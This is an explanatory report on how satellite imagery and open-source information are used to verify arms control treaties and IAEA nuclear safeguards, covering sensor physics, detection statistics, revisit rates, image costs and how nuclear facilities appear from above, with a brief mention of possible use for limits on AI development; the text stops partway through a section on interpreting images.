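# Satellite imagery and open-source news monitoring in treaty verification and nuclear safeguards, and their use for limits on AI

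## What has to be verified, and who does the watching

Verification means checking whether the parties to an international agreement are keeping it. States have done part of this from orbit since the 1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union began photographing each other's missile bases by satellite. Today governments, international agencies and private researchers combine satellite images with news reports, trade records, scientific papers and other material that anyone can lawfully obtain. They use these methods for arms control between rival powers and for nuclear safeguards, the measures by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an organization of states based in Vienna, checks that countries are not turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. Some advocates of international limits on AI development want to use the same methods, though no such limit is in force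 yet.

The difficulty is much the same in each case. A state promises to limit its missiles, or to use its uranium only for peaceful purposes, but the missiles and uranium are on its own territory, where it controls who enters. Other states can check by asking for a declaration, sending inspectors, or observing from outside. Declarations can be false. Inspectors need the state's consent and can go only where the agreement allows. Observing from outside needs no consent, which is the main reason satellites matter here, but outside observers can seldom see what is inside buildings and must rely mostly on roofs, roads and published documents.

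### Monitoring, verification and the judgment of compliance

UNIDIR's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, defines verification as gathering and analyzing information to judge whether parties are complying. Monitoring is the part that obtains the information. The National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), an American expert study, makes the same distinction and adds that the judgment should rest on all available sources, including newspapers and defectors. Usage is not uniform. Ifft's *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* reserves "verification" for a judgment at the political level but then uses the two words interchangeably.

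The distinction matters because each stage can go wrong without the others. Suppose a satellite photographs a large new radar deep inside a country. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), usually called the ABM Treaty, allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to build new radars for early warning of missile attack only along the edge of their territory, facing outward. Monitoring, in this case the photograph, shows where the radar is and which way it points. It does not show what the radar is for, so analysts have to infer that from its size, location and orientation. A government then has to decide whether to call the radar a violation and, if so, how to respond.

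That last decision is much less technical than outsiders tend to assume. In *Verification* (1985), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the physicist Allan Krass argued that nobody can assess evidence independently of the political mood at the time. Later experience supports his view. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US–Russian Arms Control*, reviewed disputes under three treaties and found that success in resolving them often depended on politics. In the United States, the State Department leads on these judgments and reports on them to Congress every year. The IAEA's director general reports to a board of member states. Better cameras improve the first stage of verification but may do little to improve this decision.

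### Counting a rival's weapons

Arms control agreements between rivals usually set numerical limits. The ABM Treaty let each side deploy defensive missiles in two areas, with no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptors in each, and a 1974 protocol cut the two areas to one. Negotiators chose to limit launchers partly because launchers can be counted. Warheads, the National Research Council explains, are small, easy to hide and kept secret, whereas the reconnaissance satellites of the early 1960s made it possible to count missiles, launchers and bombers with some confidence. The parties therefore limited these as a proxy for warheads.

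A numerical limit is also harder to check than a ban, because a single missile proves that a ban has been violated, but proving that a limit of 100 has been exceeded requires counting the rest. UNIDIR notes that this consideration encouraged the United States and the Soviet Union to abolish their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, rather than keep a few.

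Both sides did the counting with what the treaties call "national technical means of verification" (a state's own remote monitoring systems, chiefly satellites). Moscow at first called satellite photography illegal, regarding it as the same offense as the flight of the American U-2 spy plane it shot down in 1960. In 1963 it dropped the objection without explanation. Krass guesses that Soviet leaders had seen how useful such satellites would be to them. American officials helped by keeping quiet, and no president admitted to photographing the Soviet Union from space until Jimmy Carter did in 1978.

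The 1972 agreements turned this tacit acceptance into a rule. Under Article XII of the ABM Treaty, each party uses its national technical means in keeping with international law and may not interfere with the other's or deliberately conceal things so as to impede verification. The Interim Agreement on offensive missiles, as reproduced by The Aerospace Corporation (2021), repeats the two prohibitions. In both agreements, the rule against concealment requires no change in current construction, assembly or overhaul practices, so a state that already assembled missiles under a roof could go on doing so. The physicists Garwin and Sagdeev, one American and one Soviet, credit the ABM Treaty with setting the precedent.

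The rule is narrower than it looks. None of the treaties of that period defines national technical means, which Krass found remarkable because they define less important things in great detail. The Americans did not want to list their more sensitive systems, and feared that a partial list would leave the unlisted ones unprotected. As a result, each side could refuse to recognize a particular method. The Soviet Union, for instance, never accepted American listening stations in third countries as legitimate. Majalla's *How Satellites Can Save Arms Control*, an essay that first appeared in *Foreign Affairs*, adds that the rule bound only Washington and Moscow, which left out China, and covered only state-owned satellites, which left out commercial ones. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, carried the rule until the treaty expired in February 2026.

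### Correctness and completeness

Safeguards pose a different problem. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five states that had already tested nuclear weapons kept them, and every other party agreed not to acquire any but retained the right to nuclear energy. Because these other states may lawfully use uranium in reactors, safeguards have to track where the material goes. Each non-nuclear-weapon state concludes an agreement with the IAEA and declares its nuclear material, and the agency checks the accounts and inspects the plants. By August 2020, 176 such states had these agreements, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Future of IAEA Safeguards* (2020), a joint study by American and Russian experts. The formal aim is to detect in good time the diversion of a "significant quantity" of material, roughly enough for one bomb, and to deter diversion by the risk of early detection.

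Who watches whom also differs. In 1972 two rivals watched each other, and each accepted as much scrutiny as it demanded. The IAEA watches on behalf of everyone and has to treat similar cases the same way, so it devotes a lot of effort to countries that nobody suspects.

A state's declaration can be incorrect, as when a plant holds less plutonium than the books show, or incomplete, as when the state has a second plant that it never mentioned. Inspectors test correctness by taking measurements at the declared sites. To test completeness, they need to establish that nothing relevant exists anywhere else in the country, and they have no list of places to look. Inspections at declared sites cannot settle this, however many of them find nothing wrong.

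For two decades the agency concentrated mostly on the material states had declared, although its legal mandate covered all nuclear material in peaceful use, declared or not. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors uncovered a large secret nuclear program in Iraq, a party to the treaty with safeguards in force. Critics faulted the agency for missing what Iraq had not declared, not for its work on the declared material. In its statement for 1991 the agency conceded that "non-compliance with agreements could occur without detection by the Agency", particularly at undeclared facilities. North Korea's first declaration, in 1992, raised the same doubt.

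Iraq had also chosen an unexpected way to enrich uranium. It used calutrons, electromagnetic separators that were neither efficient nor economical, because it could get the knowledge and equipment. The National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021), another American expert review, uses the case to warn analysts against expecting other countries to build a bomb the way the United States would. Anyone searching for undeclared plants has to know what one might look like, as well as where it might be.

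In February 1992 the IAEA's board confirmed that the agency must give assurances about both correctness and completeness. The agency gained the means to do this in May 1997 with the Model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that states are free to join. It requires a state to supply more information and gives inspectors access to more places. According to the National Research Council, these include suspected sites as well as declared ones. By August 2020, 145 states had signed such a protocol or brought one into force. For states without one, the agency does not normally conclude that there are no undeclared activities.

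An example that the IAEA gave its board in 2014, and that the Nuclear Threat Initiative retells, shows why both tests are necessary. A state has a declared uranium processing plant and a declared research reactor. It takes some uranium from the plant, shapes it into targets in a secret workshop, irradiates the targets in the reactor to produce plutonium, and extracts the plutonium in a secret laboratory. Inspectors at the plant and the reactor have a fair chance of noticing the theft or the misuse, but they don't know where the workshop and the laboratory are. To find those sites, the agency needs leads from outside the declaration, which it seeks in satellite images and open sources as well as through its inspections.

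### The watchers

Until the end of the 1990s only a few governments had detailed pictures of other countries' territory. In September 1999 an American company launched the IKONOS satellite, and from about 2000 anyone could buy images in which one pixel covered about a meter of ground. That is coarse for military reconnaissance, but fine enough to show buildings, roads and large vehicles. By 2003 UNIDIR was writing about non-governmental groups monitoring states' compliance "whether States want them to or not".

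Governments still have the best sensors, but they also have the most trouble sharing their images, because an image reveals the capability of the camera that took it. Sharing also creates a problem for the recipient, since an international body that relies on one country for images risks its reputation for impartiality. In the 1990s, for example, the United States gave satellite photographs to the United Nations commission that was disarming Iraq and lent it a U-2 aircraft.

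The IAEA has a legal right to go inside nuclear facilities and ask questions, which no government's satellites can provide, but it is short of money for the job. The National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2023), the summary of the same review's final report, found that the agency's resources had stayed constant for years while the demands on it grew.

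Research groups and journalists buy images from the companies that own commercial satellites, compare them with news reports and official documents, and publish what they find. They can do this immediately, without asking a foreign ministry, and readers can check the evidence. But these groups and journalists can be wrong, because they rely almost entirely on open sources and rarely get to visit the site. According to the National Academies, public data can complement what governments collect, but hasty or partial disclosures can also close off diplomatic options or teach the other side to hide better.

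### How good is the watch?

Four measures describe how well any of these watchers performs. Suppose a country has 1,010 industrial sites, 10 of which are secretly breaking an agreement. An analyst examines images of all 1,010 and flags 59 as suspicious.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating sites | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Innocent sites | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The detection probability is the chance that the analyst flags a real violation, here 9 out of 10, or 90 percent. The false alarm rate is the chance of flagging an innocent site, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5 percent. Precision is the share of flagged sites that really are violations, which is only 9 out of 59, or about 15 percent. Recall is the share of violations that the analyst flags, which in this example is the same as the detection probability. People who work on treaties tend to use detection probability and false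 alarm rate, while people who build search software tend to use precision and recall.

Precision is low because violations are rare, not because the analyst is careless. With one violator among the thousand innocent sites, the same analyst would raise about 50 false alarms and at most one true one. Stricter criteria would reduce false alarms but would usually miss more violations. The IAEA's technical parameters have long included both sides of this trade-off, detection probability and false alarm probability. The agency aims to keep the first "as high as possible" and the second "as low as possible".

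An agency can measure its precision by following up its alarms, but it cannot measure its recall this way because it does not know about the violations it missed. It can test its recall on known sites and hope that unknown ones resemble them.

Monitoring can be useful without catching every violation, because a government that is thinking of cheating has to consider the chance of discovery. Suppose it would gain G from a violation that stayed secret and lose L from one that was discovered, and the chance of discovery is p. On average, it gains from cheating only if (1 − p) × G is larger than p × L. If p is 30 percent, it can expect to lose by cheating when L is more than about 2.3 times G. The chance of discovery also grows over time. A 30 percent chance each year adds up to 83 percent over five years if each year's chance is independent of the others. The true figure is probably somewhat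 lower, since a site that is well hidden in its first year is likely to be well hidden in its fifth.

UNIDIR makes the same argument without the algebra: even a weak system deters to some degree, because the cheater can never be sure of escaping notice or of how long the secret will last. Several independent sources deter more than one does, since the cheater has to fool all of them at once. The handbook's test is whether the system has a reasonable chance of revealing a militarily significant violation in time for the other parties to act. All of this assumes that the cheater loses something by being exposed. If a government does not mind exposure, L is close to zero and no value of p short of certainty will deter it. Monitoring can then only give the other parties warning, so they want to spot the preparations as well as the finished violation.

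## What satellite sensors can and cannot resolve

Whether satellites can give that kind of early warning depends on what their sensors record, in how much detail, and how often the satellites pass over a site. Optical cameras record reflected sunlight. Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and record the echoes. Thermal sensors detect the heat objects give off, and spectral sensors split reflected light into bands so that analysts can tell one material from another. None can show what is under a solid roof. Their other weaknesses differ a good deal, so analysts like to have more than one kind of image of the same site.

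### Optical cameras

An optical satellite is a telescope pointed at the ground. Its mirror focuses sunlight onto an electronic detector, and the result looks like an aerial photograph. The size of the mirror sets a limit on detail, because light spreads slightly when it passes through an opening of limited width (diffraction). A single point on the ground therefore becomes a small blurred disc in the image, and two points that are too close together merge into one. The smallest separation at which they remain distinct is roughly:

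resolution ≈ 1.22 × wavelength × altitude ÷ aperture

The aperture is the diameter of the mirror. WorldView-3, an American commercial satellite launched in 2014, has an aperture of about 1.1 m and orbits at about 617 km. For green light, with a wavelength of 550 billionths of a meter, the smallest separation a mirror of that size can resolve on the ground from that altitude is 1.22 × 0.00000055 × 617,000 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.38 m.

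A bigger mirror would give a sharper image, but it is heavy and expensive to launch. A lower orbit also sharpens the image. At 300 km the same telescope could separate points 18 cm apart, but air drag at that height would bring a satellite down unless it kept firing its engine. The American company Albedo obtained a license in 2021 to sell images with a resolution of about 10 cm from very low orbits, according to *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025), a proposal for checking nuclear arms limits from orbit.

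Resolving detail much smaller than 10 cm is difficult for any satellite operator, because the atmosphere also blurs the image. SIPRI's *The technology of verification*, a chapter of Krass's 1985 study, considers a 2.4 m mirror, the size of the Hubble Space Telescope's, pointed down from 200 km. Diffraction alone would limit its resolution to about 5 cm. Turbulence adds 5 to 10 cm, and the chapter's overall estimate is 10 to 15 cm on a clear day. Later evidence fits this estimate well. In August 2019 President Trump posted a classified photograph of a failed Iranian rocket launch, which outside analysts traced to an American reconnaissance satellite, and it showed that such satellites could reach 10 cm or better. Contrary to popular belief, spy satellites almost certainly cannot read license plates.

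The best commercial images are about three times coarser than that photograph. According to Defense One's *‘Hybrid constellations’ are making it hard for militaries to hide* (2026), the American company Vantor, formerly Maxar, has ten satellites with resolutions of 30 to 40 cm and plans to add 20 cm ones, in a fleet it expects to complete after 2029. Its competitor Planet has six satellites at 30 cm. Some companies also advertise 15 cm images, which they make by sharpening 30 cm ones with software. Sharpening makes edges easier to see but cannot recover details the camera did not record.

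Sharper cameras also cover less ground. WorldView-3 photographs a strip 13 km wide, while Planet's shoebox-sized satellites, which have 3.7 m pixels, cover 77 km. These figures come from Morić's *Capabilities of commercial satellite Earth observation systems and applications for nuclear verification*, which catalogs commercial satellites as of September 2021. In practice, someone has to suspect a place before a high-resolution camera photographs it often.

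Optical cameras cannot take useful images in darkness or through cloud, fog or smoke. Their images are easy to interpret and, unlike radar images, show paint. Morić and Korda suggest that a future treaty could require identification codes on the wings of nuclear bombers. Analysts could count the bombers by radar in any weather, but would need optical images to read the codes.

### How fine a pixel has to be

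Companies describe their images by ground sampling distance, the width on the ground that one pixel covers. People usually call this the resolution, though strictly that is how far apart two points must be to be told apart. WorldView-3's pixels cover 31 cm, but diffraction merges two points of green light that are less than 38 cm apart, so smaller pixels would mostly record the same blur in more detail.

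A pixel records only the average brightness of the ground it covers. In an image with 10 m pixels, a truck 10 m long and 2.5 m wide fills a quarter of one pixel and shows up, at best, as a slight change of tone. With 1 m pixels, it covers about 25 of them and looks like a small rectangle. With 30 cm pixels, it covers about 280, and an analyst can start to tell what kind of truck it is.

The resolution needed therefore depends on the task. In 1996 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency circulated a table of these requirements, which Morić and Korda reproduce. Part of it appears below, with resolutions in meters.

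| Target | Detect | Identify general type | Identify precisely | Describe | Analyze technically |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 10–20 | 5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Aircraft | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| Missile sites | 3 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.045 |
| Vehicles | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.0045 |
| Rockets and artillery | 1 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Parts of nuclear weapons | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.0015 |

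Detecting an aircraft means noticing that one is there. Identifying its general type might mean telling a bomber from a transport, and identifying it precisely means telling one kind of bomber from another. Describing it means measuring it and making out its parts. Commercial images at 30 cm allow precise identification of everything in this selection except rockets and artillery, but are too coarse to describe an aircraft or a vehicle.

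The numbers are old rules of thumb, which the agency took from sources published between 1978 and 1988. The row for parts of nuclear weapons has little practical use, because states seldom leave such parts outdoors. An object's contrast with its background matters as well as its size. *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology* (Pabian, 2015), a report for the European Commission's research center, describes a search for two hikers lost in the Andes. Their footprints showed up in 50 cm images because the tracks formed a long line across clean snow. A gray vehicle on gray concrete could be much harder to find.

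American analysts also grade images by what someone can do with them, using the National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale, which runs from 0 to 9. Pabian rates WorldView-3's images at 6.0 because an analyst can tell a sedan from a station wagon in them, though the company selling the images claimed only 5.7.

### Radar

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) works at night because it supplies its own illumination, and its microwaves pass through cloud and smoke. Microwaves are far longer than light waves, however, and longer waves give blurrier images for an antenna of a given size. Many commercial radar satellites use a wavelength of about 3.1 cm. At that wavelength, the diffraction formula gives a 3.5 m antenna at 525 km a resolution coarser than 5 km without aperture synthesis.

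Engineers get around this by using the satellite's movement. The radar sends out thousands of pulses as it flies along and records the strength and timing of each echo. A computer then combines the echoes as if a single enormous antenna had received them at once. To resolve 25 cm along the direction of flight, the computer needs echoes from at least 30 km of the satellite's path, which the satellite covers in about four seconds. Resolution in the other direction, away from the flight path, equals the speed of light divided by twice the range of frequencies in each pulse, so a range of 600 megahertz gives 25 cm.

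Commercial radar images are now about as detailed as commercial satellite photographs. NASA, which buys images from the American company Umbra for approved researchers, lists scenes 5 km across with a resolution of 25 cm. Umbra added 16 cm images to its catalog in August 2023, Peter B. de Selding reported in *Space Intel Report*. The Finnish company ICEYE has the largest commercial radar fleet. In *From Decade-Long Ordeal to Routine Operations*, its American subsidiary, ICEYE US, counts more than 60 satellites launched since 2018.

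A 25 cm radar image is harder to read than a photograph of the same resolution. Metal objects and corners send back strong echoes and look bright, while calm water and smooth tarmac reflect the pulse away and look black. Tall structures appear to lean toward the satellite, and a grainy pattern covers the whole image. The bright echoes help analysts find vehicles, cranes and fences, including fences that vegetation hides from an optical camera.

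Metal and concrete block microwaves of this length, but thin fabric may not. Koizumi (2023), in *Chinaʼs ICBM Silo Constructions In Hami Area*, set out to test whether radar could penetrate the large inflatable tents that China had put up over its missile silo construction sites.

### Detecting change and movement by radar

Radar becomes much more useful when a satellite images the same place twice from nearly the same position. The simplest method is to compare the brightness of the two images. If a bright spot in Monday's image is missing on Friday, a metal object has probably left. This works for trucks and aircraft but misses changes that don't affect the ground's average brightness, such as tire tracks across gravel.

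Coherent change detection can find the tracks. For each pixel the radar records the phase of the echo as well as its strength, meaning the point that the returning wave has reached in its cycle when it arrives. A pixel on gravel combines the echoes of many stones. If nobody disturbs them, their echoes add up in almost the same way a few days later. A truck that shifts the stones by a centimeter scrambles the phase, although the gravel looks just as bright as before. Analysts measure the similarity of two images over a small window of neighboring pixels:

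coherence = |Σ s₁s₂*| ÷ √(Σ|s₁|² × Σ|s₂|²)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the values of the same pixel in the two images, each a complex number that combines strength and phase. The asterisk reverses the sign of the phase, so the phase of the product is the phase difference between the images. If that difference is the same across the window, the terms add up and the coherence is close to 1. If the differences are random, the terms mostly cancel and the coherence falls toward 0.

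Morić and Korda show two examples made with ICEYE's data. One shows the tracks of military vehicles in fields near a base at Yelnya, in western Russia, before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The other shows where vehicles, and possibly people, moved around an electrical substation in Alberta between two passes in May 2023. Neither example required a satellite to be overhead during the movement. The method is especially useful for monitoring because it recovers some of what happened between images.

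However, it does not show who or what caused the change. Rain, snow, wind and growing plants also destroy coherence. The Alberta site was on compacted sand, which holds its coherence well when undisturbed. A forest clearing would give a much noisier result. Morić and Korda suggest that states could help by covering the roads to weapons stores with compacted sand, or by laying metal chains across the roads that a passing truck would displace.

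If the ground stays coherent, the phase can also reveal whether it has risen or sunk. This is radar interferometry. When the ground moves away from the satellite by a distance d, the pulse travels an extra 2d there and back, and the phase shifts accordingly:

movement = wavelength × phase change ÷ 4π

The phase change is measured in radians, with 2π radians in a full cycle. At a wavelength of 3.1 cm, a quarter-cycle shift corresponds to 3.9 mm of movement. The radar can measure movements far smaller than its pixels because it compares the timing of waves and does not need to resolve the edges of objects.

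Interferometry measures movement only toward or away from the satellite. The phase also repeats every 1.55 cm, so a sudden drop of exactly that much would look like no movement. Moist air delays the radar pulses, which looks like ground movement. Analysts deal with these problems by comparing dozens of images taken over months, which can bring the precision down to about a millimeter. That is enough to detect a building expanding in the heat, or ground slowly sinking, which may indicate digging underneath. But pumping out groundwater also makes the surface sink, so subsidence proves little by itself, though it gives analysts a reason to look further.

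### Thermal infrared

Every object gives off radiation. At room temperature most of it is infrared, with wavelengths around 10 millionths of a meter, and the total rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature. SIPRI calculates that an object at 84°C therefore emits about twice as much as one at 20°C. A thermal sensor records this radiation, so it needs no sunlight. Operators often prefer to use it at night, when the sun is not warming roofs and roads.

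The long wavelength makes thermal images less detailed. At a wavelength of 10 millionths of a meter, the 1.1 m telescope at 617 km can resolve only about 7 m. Of the systems in Morić's 2021 catalog, the South Korean satellite KOMPSAT-3A took the sharpest thermal images, with a resolution of 5.5 m at a somewhat shorter infrared wavelength. Free thermal images from the American Landsat satellites have pixels of about 100 m.

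Thermal images are coarse, but they can show whether a plant is running, which a photograph of its roof usually cannot. Analysts have tried them on data centers for the same reason. Pabian gives an example from Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear site, where a Landsat thermal image from September 2014 showed a hot spot about 60 m across at one corner of the uranium enrichment plant. Sharper optical images of that corner showed two banks of small cooling units. The thermal image was too coarse to show which bank was running, but an optical image from the previous January showed white patches beside both, probably frozen vapor, which suggested that both had been in use.

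A cool reading is much weaker evidence than a warm one, because each pixel averages a large area. A cooling unit that measures 10 m by 10 m and is 20°C warmer than its surroundings fills 1 percent of a 100 m pixel and raises the average by about 0.2°C, which could easily be lost among the temperature differences between roofs and bare soil. Cloud also blocks thermal radiation. The sensor measures only a building's outer surface, so a plant that is well insulated or sends its heat into a river may show little heat at the roof.

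### Multispectral and hyperspectral images

Materials that look alike to the eye can reflect other wavelengths differently. Living plants, for example, are very bright in the near infrared, just beyond visible red, while most green paint is not. Analysts have long used this difference to detect camouflage. A multispectral sensor records a few broad bands, typically blue, green, red and near infrared. A hyperspectral sensor records up to several hundred narrow bands, enough to plot a detailed curve of how much light a surface reflects at each wavelength and compare it with the curves of known minerals.

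Splitting light into bands leaves less of it in each, so the pixels have to be larger to collect enough. WorldView-3 has a resolution of 31 cm in black and white but only 1.24 m in color. The sharp color pictures in the press combine the two, so the color of a very small object in them is unreliable. The satellite also records shortwave infrared, which passes through smoke and thick haze, at a resolution of 3.7 m. Hyperspectral pixels are larger still. The smallest in Morić's catalog, from the Chinese company Zhuhai Orbita, measured 10 m, and those of the Italian satellite PRISMA measure 30 m.

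Hyperspectral images have such large pixels because they also record chemical information. According to Pabian, they can help determine whether a suspicious mill is processing uranium ore or another ore, such as copper or iron. The method needs sunlight and a clear sky. It measures only the top layer of the material, so a tarpaulin hides a heap of ore entirely. If the heap is smaller than a pixel, its signal mixes with that of the soil around it.

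### Orbits, revisits and cloud

An image shows a single moment, so what analysts can learn depends as much on the time between images as on the size of the pixels. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about an hour and a half. In that time the Earth turns more than 20 degrees, so the satellite's next orbit passes over a different strip of ground. A single satellite may need days to return to the same place, although it can shorten the wait by tilting its camera sideways, which produces somewhat less detailed images.

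Most imaging satellites use sun-synchronous orbits, so they cross any given place at about the same solar time each day. Shadows fall in much the same direction from one day to the next, which makes images easier to compare. But these orbits also mean that most optical satellites pass at similar hours. Pabian writes that in 2015 they generally passed between 10:30 and 11:30 in the morning, with WorldView-3 passing at around 1:30 in the afternoon. A crew that moved equipment only at dusk could have avoided being photographed for months. Some newer fleets include satellites in other orbits, which pass at varying hours.

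Companies have mainly shortened the intervals by launching more satellites. In 2026, according to Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space*, Vantor could return to high-priority places 15 times a day, and Planet's fleet of about 200 satellites photographed much of the Earth daily. Vantor takes images on those visits when a customer wants them, while Planet photographs most places whether or not anyone has asked, and so builds up an archive. Planet's archive is therefore more likely than Vantor's to show when construction of a newly discovered suspicious building began, though only with pixels of several meters.

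A satellite in geostationary orbit, which turns with the Earth, could in principle watch one place continuously. But it would be about 35,800 km away, 58 times as far as WorldView-3, and the same telescope would resolve only 22 m from there. Radar can also work from that distance. Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post* that a Chinese radar satellite in a geosynchronous orbit had tracked an oil tanker, but the ship was 340 m long, and a truck would be much harder to follow.

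Morić (2022) simulated a single constellation of the 300 commercial optical and radar satellites that had a resolution of 5 m or better and whose images were on sale in September 2021. His slides for Princeton University show that, averaged over the northern hemisphere, the optical satellites could observe a place at intervals of less than six hours and the radar satellites at intervals of less than two. He concluded that the satellites could image China's newly discovered missile fields every few hours, often enough to notice new construction or the loading of a missile into a silo.

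That is best read as an upper limit for 2021. The 300 satellites belonged to competing companies and to governments, including China's and Russia's, so no customer could have directed them all at one place. Many also had resolutions near the 5 m cutoff, which is too coarse to detect an aircraft according to the 1996 table. But companies have since launched many more satellites, especially radar ones, so today's figures are probably better.

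Even a timely optical pass is useless if there is cloud in the way. Let c be the probability of cloud over the site on any one pass. If n passes are independent of one another, the chance of at least one clear view is:

1 − cⁿ

If a site is cloudy 60 percent of the time and each pass is independent, the chance of at least one clear view is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87 percent, with four passes and 98 percent with eight. In practice, a cloud bank can sit over a region for days, so four passes on one afternoon amount to little more than a single try, with a chance of success nearer 40 percent than 87. Some places have a cloudy season that lasts for months. In others, cloud tends to build up at a particular time of day, and a sun-synchronous satellite that passes at that time will encounter it repeatedly. Additional optical satellites therefore help less than the formula suggests unless they pass on different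 days or at different hours, while radar satellites avoid the problem because they can image through cloud.

### Free images and paid ones

Anyone can download free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, which photograph most places about every five days with 10 m pixels. Landsat images are also free. Their color pixels are 30 m wide, but the archive goes back to 1972, so it is useful for dating the construction of older sites. Europe's Sentinel-1 satellites provide free radar images at 5 m or coarser. According to the 1996 table, these resolutions are enough to find roads, and the finer ones are enough to notice a large clearing or a new group of buildings, but not to identify what is parked there. Google Earth shows much sharper commercial images for free, but the user cannot choose the date, and the newest image of a place that attracts little interest may be years old.

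High-resolution satellite images cost much less than they once did. According to Pabian, a single archived image cost $3,000 to $4,000 in the 1990s and early 2000s. By 2015 one American company was charging as little as $350 for an archived image of 25 square kilometers and about $500 for a new one, and a telephone app sold some archived images of one square kilometer for $10. Those prices are more than ten years old and are now only a rough guide. At those prices, a research group can afford to watch a few known sites, but one set of archived images covering a country of one million square kilometers, about the size of Egypt, would cost $14 million at the list price of $14 per square kilometer. The set would also start to go out of date immediately.

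Most companies will sell to private customers as well as to governments. According to The Space Review, this now includes high-resolution radar, which for decades was largely a military tool. Maxar and Planet have given free images to large news organizations, and the European Space Agency has offered free commercial images to researchers who submit a suitable proposal. But governments are the industry's most important customers. In December 2025, Germany signed a €1.7 billion agreement with ICEYE and the arms manufacturer Rheinmetall for a radar network of its own. Maxar has also let customers with their own ground stations take full control of a satellite's camera during reserved periods. A small research group cannot compete with such customers for a satellite's time during a crisis, and companies or their governments sometimes withhold images altogether.

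Analysts usually search with free or coarse images and buy sharp ones only for places that look interesting, which saves a great deal of money. But a site that does not stand out at 10 m resolution will probably never be imaged at 30 cm unless a news report, an informant or some other source gives an analyst a reason to order the image.

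## Recognizing nuclear facilities from above

How easy a nuclear site is to recognize in a satellite image depends on what happens inside it. A nuclear weapon needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either one starts with mining uranium. The route to highly enriched uranium then runs through a conversion plant and an enrichment plant, and the route to plutonium runs through a reactor and a reprocessing plant. Mines and reactors are usually easy to recognize, but enrichment and reprocessing plants, which produce the weapon material itself, are much harder.

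### From ore to weapon material

Uranium ore is mostly ordinary rock. A mill near the mine crushes the ore, dissolves out the uranium and dries it into a powder called yellowcake. In Science & Global Security, Ewing and colleagues used satellite images to estimate that North Korea's Pyongsan mill can process at most about 360,000 tons of ore a year, yielding about 90 tons of uranium. Nearly all the rest of the ore becomes waste, called tailings, which mills dump in ponds or heaps that keep growing and are easy to see even in free images. Pabian notes that a typical mill also has large settling tanks and a storage area for chemicals such as sulfuric acid. Mills for other metals have much the same equipment, so an analyst may recognize a mill without being able to tell which metal it extracts.

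Uranium mines that use in-situ leaching, now the main commercial method, have no tailings. They pump a solution down one set of wells and draw uranium-bearing liquid up another, so no rock comes to the surface. According to the German Federal Foreign Office's verification study *Toward Nuclear Disarmament* (2021), a secret operation of this kind could supply a small weapons program and be particularly hard to find. CISAC, a security research center at Stanford University, combined free multispectral images with geological studies to search for unknown North Korean uranium mines when Pyongsan was the only one publicly known.

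A conversion plant turns yellowcake into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas when warmed. From above, it looks like any other chemical plant. It emits 100 to 1,000 times as much uranium as a centrifuge enrichment plant, according to the Federal Foreign Office study, but satellites cannot detect such traces. Detecting them requires sampling the air nearby, and good filters would remove most of the uranium before it left the plant.

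Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from 0.7 percent in natural uranium to a few percent for most power reactors or about 90 percent for weapons. Most modern plants do this by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges, tall, thin machines that stand in rows and are connected in groups called cascades, where gas passes from one machine to the next. A plant that makes enough material for one bomb a year can run on roughly 100 kilowatts, less than many supermarkets use. It needs no tall stack, heavy power line or river, so its hall can look like a warehouse. The Federal Foreign Office study slightly overstates the case in saying that centrifuge plants need no cooling infrastructure, since Pabian found cooling units outside the halls at Yongbyon. But many ordinary factories have cooling units too, and analysts once mistook a Syrian cotton mill for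 a centrifuge plant.

Reactors are much more conspicuous because they produce a lot of heat. The Federal Foreign Office study estimates that a small weapons program needs a reactor of about 30 megawatts, which can make about 8 kg of plutonium a year. Removing 30 megawatts of heat with water that warms by 10°C takes about 0.7 cubic meters of water per second. The reactor therefore needs a pump house and an outlet on a river or the sea, or else cooling towers. Most reactors also have a ventilation stack and a thick-walled building, often domed. Those that generate electricity have a turbine hall, a switchyard and power lines. Coal-fired power stations share several of these features, but they have black heaps of coal, with conveyors leading to the boilers. A state can still disguise a reactor, as Syria did at Al Kibar, but it has many features to hide.

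Reprocessing plants dissolve used reactor fuel in acid and separate out the plutonium. The fuel is so radioactive that operators work by remote control behind very thick concrete walls. Satellites can photograph these walls during construction, but once the roof is on, the building may look like any other industrial plant, and it can be very small. The most distinctive sign of reprocessing is krypton-85, a radioactive gas that escapes when the fuel dissolves. Imaging satellites cannot detect it, and even with detectors on the ground, it is hard to distinguish a small plant's krypton from that of large declared plants.

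Waste stores vary from tanks and trenches to plain sheds. Pabian identified a likely waste store near Anarak in Iran, a 75 by 25 m building that could easily be a warehouse. The exclusion zone around it set it apart, as did an Iranian news report from October 2014 that the country's nuclear chief had visited a waste store in the province.

### From an image to a judgment

Analysts start by fixing the coordinates, the date and time of the image, and the angle of the camera. A view from straight overhead hides the walls of buildings and makes a dome look like a flat disc. Shadows restore some of what is missing, because on level ground:

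height = shadow length × tan(elevation of the sun)

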